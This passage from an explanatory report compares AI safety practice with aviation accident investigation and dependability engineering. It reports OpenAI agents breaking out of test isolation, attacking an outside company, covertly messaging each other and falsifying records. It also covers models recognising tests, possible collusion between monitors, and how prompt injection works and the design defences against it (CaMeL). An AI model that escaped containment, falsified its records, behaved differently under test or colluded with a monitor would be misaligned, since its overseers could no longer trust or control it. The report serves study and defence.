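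METR and Redwood's investigation was more independent than an internal review. The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They spent six days at the company, spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. The investigators state that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

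Air-accident investigators rely on manufacturers too. Thales examined its own computers in the JetBlue case, but the NTSB observed the work and will decide what the results mean. METR and Redwood could question OpenAI's researchers, but they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards were effective, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned remedies would work. An air-accident report would normally have to address the equivalent questions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

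The investigators also had so many records that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because the systems it records can't rewrite its data.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. These would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Aviation already works this way. In the JetBlue case, there was a preliminary report after three months and a final one much later.

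OpenAI took the model behind most of the attack out of use. In August it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This was a serious step, but OpenAI chose what to stop and could decide when to restart, whereas JetBlue had no such choice about the A320 update.

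### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for the most capable AI systems with long-established practice in safety-critical industries. A safety case sets out a claim about a system, an argument for it and the supporting evidence. For OpenAI's July tests, the main claim might have been that no agent could harm an outside company. The argument could have been that isolation would contain the agents, and that monitoring would stop any that escaped. The evidence would have included attempts to break the isolation and tests of the monitoring.

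Writing this down might have exposed a gap. OpenAI states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. A reviewer of the safety case could have asked whether those guardrails, or something equally good, would be running during the tests. The escapes in earlier weeks would also have counted against the claim of isolation, if anyone had been responsible for updating the case.

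In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies safety cases to training, not only to finished products. Developers need such cases because a model can cause harm before its release, as the July attack showed. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer needs permission for test flights as well as passenger flights. But a safety case is a weak check if the developer both writes it and decides whether it is good enough. Boeing's engineers at least had to answer to the FAA, although some of them didn't tell it what they knew.

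### Pledges, audits and orders

AI developers already have some legal duties to report incidents. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects certain employees who raise serious concerns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with California's law and the EU's AI Act. It covers the models OpenAI releases and, in some cases, internal use that could let a model get around human oversight.

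Two commitments from September 2026 could give outsiders earlier access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. METR's investigators first arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator already working there might have noticed the escapes before the attack, but this would help only if the evaluator could also warn somebody outside the company, which the FAA's representatives at Boeing failed to do.

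Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. A developer that released a model every ten weeks would release five or six more before then. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors examine. Checking that a company followed its own procedures is much easier than checking that those procedures make its models safe. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show could also miss a result like Boeing's simulator test.

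OpenAI is now calling on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), much as aviation's leaders pressed for regulation before the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The details would matter, because a company can support regulation in general and still oppose giving a regulator the power to stop a training run.

The EU has the closest equivalent to an airworthiness directive. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But this power applies to models on the European market, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never released. It would also be hard to decide which other models need the same fix. A mechanic can check whether an A320 has the faulty software version. METR notes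 that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards, but nobody has established whether the cause is the same.

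## Do these principles hold when the system pursues goals or faces an attacker?

Whether a dependability method works depends partly on where the fault comes from. Most of the failures in earlier sections began with a worn part or an honest mistake, but in the Hugging Face incident, agents searched for gaps in their isolation, as human hackers do.

Random faults come from wear, radiation or chance, as when a particle struck the JetBlue A320's computer. Nobody causes them deliberately, so engineers can count them and estimate a rate per hour. A design fault takes effect whenever a certain input arrives, and it also has a rate as long as inputs arrive in the same mix as in testing. But an intelligent party, such as a criminal or an AI agent pursuing a goal, can search for a fault and trigger it on purpose.

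### What an attacker does to one in a billion

Suppose a program gives a dangerous output for one possible input in a billion, and receives one random input per second. It will fail about once every 32 years. An attacker who has a copy of the program and tries 1,000 inputs per second will find a bad one in about 12 days on average, and can then use that input to make every other copy fail whenever they choose.

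In general, the chance of a failure on one use is

P = Σ q(x) f(x),

where q(x) is the share of uses in which input x arrives, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Testing estimates P for the q of ordinary use. An attacker chooses q, and can put all of it on an input that fails, which makes P equal to 1.

Security engineers therefore ask how much work an attack would take. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. An attacker is extremely unlikely to find the key because nobody knows a method much faster than guessing, but engineers have no similar assurance that a bug will be hard to find.

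The earlier guard calculation multiplied a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous command by a one in 100 chance of a faulty guard. If an attacker can trigger the dangerous command on every flight, only the second number still applies, and the chance of failure rises to as much as one in 100. The engineers' confidence in the guard still counts, because an attacker can't exploit a fault that isn't there. Byzantine agreement also tolerates malicious parts, but only up to a fixed number, and a flaw that an attacker finds in one copy of a program is present in every copy.

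### Eight principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing systems that people will try to misuse. The table applies them to an AI agent that answers a company's email.

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give each program only the powers its job needs. | The agent can read the support mailbox but not the payroll. |
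| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse whatever nobody has permitted. | The agent can write only to addresses on a list. |
| Complete mediation | Check every access. | Software checks the tenth message to an address as well as the first. |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple. | The check is a page of ordinary code. |
| Open design | Don't rely on keeping the design secret. | The check works even if an attacker has read its code. |
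| Separation of privilege | Require two keys instead of one. | Two managers must approve a large refund. |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users. | Each customer's case has its own memory. |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly. | A manager sees a few clear requests a day. |

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard in security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The seL4 operating-system core shows the value of simplicity, since its small size made it possible to prove it correct, but most software is far larger.

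Developers of AI agents often ignore even least privilege. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that programming agents often have access to an entire project folder, which may contain passwords.

### When text acts as a command

Learned systems also have weaknesses that Saltzer and Schroeder did not have to consider. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, such as a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice. Suppose a node in a neural network adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 1 or −1. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by one unit, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 100. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change, the total can move by 10,000. A network that is accurate despite camera noise may therefore still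 be easy to fool.

For language models, the main danger is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads acts as a command. A user may ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message may tell it to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The assistant receives the request and the message as one stream of text. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known reliable way to make a model obey one kind of text while safely processing another.

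Developers have tried to protect models by adding warnings to their instructions, training them to ignore commands in documents, and filtering suspicious text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get forbidden answers. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the original tests, which usually used a fixed list of known attacks, attackers almost never succeeded against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

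Even a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks may not be enough. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99 per cent chance in 500. Willison therefore calls 99 per cent "a failing grade" in security, although it would be a good result against random faults.

### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues instead assume that a model will obey any malicious text it reads. Their system, CaMeL, prevents that text from reaching the model that makes decisions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

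Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One model, called the privileged model, sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, get the address and send the reminder. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A second, quarantined model with no access to tools reads the email and returns the address. A command hidden in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email.

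The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a criminal's address instead of Bob's. To guard against this, the interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the data inherits its labels. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against rules the user or company has set. If a rule allows email only to trusted recipients, an unfamiliar address taken from a message fails the check, and the interpreter can refuse to send the reminder or ask the user first. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes these rules as small functions that return "allow" or "deny".

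CaMeL applies several of the 1975 principles. The quarantined model can only read, the interpreter checks every tool call, and neither protection depends on secrecy.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some documents contain injected commands. They reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and stopped almost every attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains the two attacks that the benchmark counted as successful. One was a quotation from hotel reviews that the benchmark had misclassified. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document. Separating commands from data can't detect tampering in a document that the user has told the agent to follow.

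Other researchers have found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in an AgentDojo test but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The developers of this rival system ran the test and had to adapt CaMeL's software for it, which may explain part of the difference.

CaMeL also has a more basic problem, identified in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026): it has to write its program before it sees any documents, which makes it difficult to change plans during a task. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change, but all 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* do, for example because a website asks for a code that it has just sent by email. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models tested, although one of them, GPT-4o, completed 53 per cent without a defence. No attack succeeded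 either, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing. The models were fairly old, and a better planner could foresee more of the possible steps.

Another experiment suggests that better planning does help. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes instructions in advance for many possible situations, such as a window that may or may not appear. With up to five attempts per task, the system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could no longer add actions but could sometimes mislead the agent into choosing the wrong planned action. The attacks still succeeded when a second model checked what the first had seen. An attacker can look for a single input that fools both models, so redundancy gives less protection here than against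 random mistakes.

### Secure agents can form an insecure system

Companies increasingly have one agent assign work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such a group can be insecure even if every agent uses CaMeL. One agent reads an infected document and treats its contents as untrusted, but then includes some of the text in a message to a second agent, which treats the message as a trusted request. The error is in how the agents communicate, much as aircraft accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification.

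Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each message separate channels for instructions and data, and by hiding the data from the receiving agent's planner. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models.

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% |

On a separate set of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

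By the rule of three, 949 failed attacks would put the success rate below about 0.3 per cent. But that limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark, and an attacker can invent others. The main reason to trust the repair is its design, which keeps untrusted text away from every planner. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits on agents by inserting the harmful action directly, as if an attack on the model had already succeeded, and checking whether the software outside the model blocks it. This method depends less on the tester's skill as an attacker.

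### When the model itself may be the adversary

Limits of this kind don't depend on why a model attempts something harmful. Odersky and colleagues assume the model may be hostile. Their agents have to write their actions in a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that could send secret data to the wrong place. The agents performed about as well as without this restriction. But someone still has to decide which data is secret and which actions to allow. Tests, redundancy and isolation also become less reliable if the model's goals conflict with the developer's.

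Testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. An engine cannot detect that it is on a test stand, but a language model can sometimes recognise a test from its wording or from an unrealistic situation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a model had become more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the model in early 2026. Apollo had seen no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that the results provided little evidence either way.

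Recognising a fifth of tests would not by itself distort the results much. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 per cent of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, they will measure 0.01 per cent, a hundred times too low. In that case, only about 30 of every 3,000 tests are informative about ordinary use. Passing all 3,000 would normally put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but passing the 30 informative ones only puts it below 10 per cent. A model's written reasoning may also understate how often it recognises tests, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

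### Copies that cooperate and prisoners that search

Redundancy depends on copies not coordinating their failures. Suppose two AI monitors each miss one harmful action in 100. If they err independently, both will miss the same action about once in 10,000. But if there is even a 1 per cent chance that they cooperate with the agent they are monitoring, both will miss about one in 100, so the second monitor adds almost nothing. This is worse than the shared mistakes of the student programmers, because a developer can't estimate the chance of cooperation by counting past errors.

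Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, and others in which groups of agents coordinated in ways that resembled collusion. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. A monitor should be less likely to collude with an agent if it comes from a different developer and the two can't communicate. Ordinary software that enforces a spending limit can't collude, though an agent may find a bug in it.

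Isolation relies on the assumption that whatever is isolated will not look for a way out. An engine fire gets past a barrier only if it happens to reach a gap, but an AI agent can try one possible gap after another. If a test environment has 1,000 settings and engineers get each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Most such mistakes would never matter with ordinary software. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account.

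### Can developers train models to cooperate?

Developers have some influence over a model's goals, which have so far appeared only as a danger. Unlike an aircraft part, a model can detect a gap in its own containment and report it, and developers can train it to do so. If this training works, the model becomes an extra safety measure that can deal with situations nobody wrote a rule for.

There is some evidence that such training works. Apollo and OpenAI trained a version of OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. After the training, it took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, in 0.4 per cent of test cases, down from 13 per cent. Newer models also resist prompt injection better. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, released in 2025,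 but never against the newer GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues found that a model specially trained to ignore injected commands balanced security and usefulness better than the other defences they tested.

However, this evidence has weaknesses. Apollo and OpenAI found that models take fewer covert actions when they recognise a test, so part of the fall in covert actions in their experiment may come from models recognising tests better. The specially trained model was based on one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated with stronger attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general resistance, because adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have succeeded against every leading model included.

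Even so, cutting the rate of covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent would be useful in a system that also has guards. If a guard misses one covert action in 100 both before and after the training, the share that gets through falls from 0.13 per cent to 0.004 per cent. But if the trained model takes covert actions only when the guard is likely to miss them, the guard may stop hardly any, and up to 0.4 per cent could get through, compared with 0.13 per cent for the untrained model.
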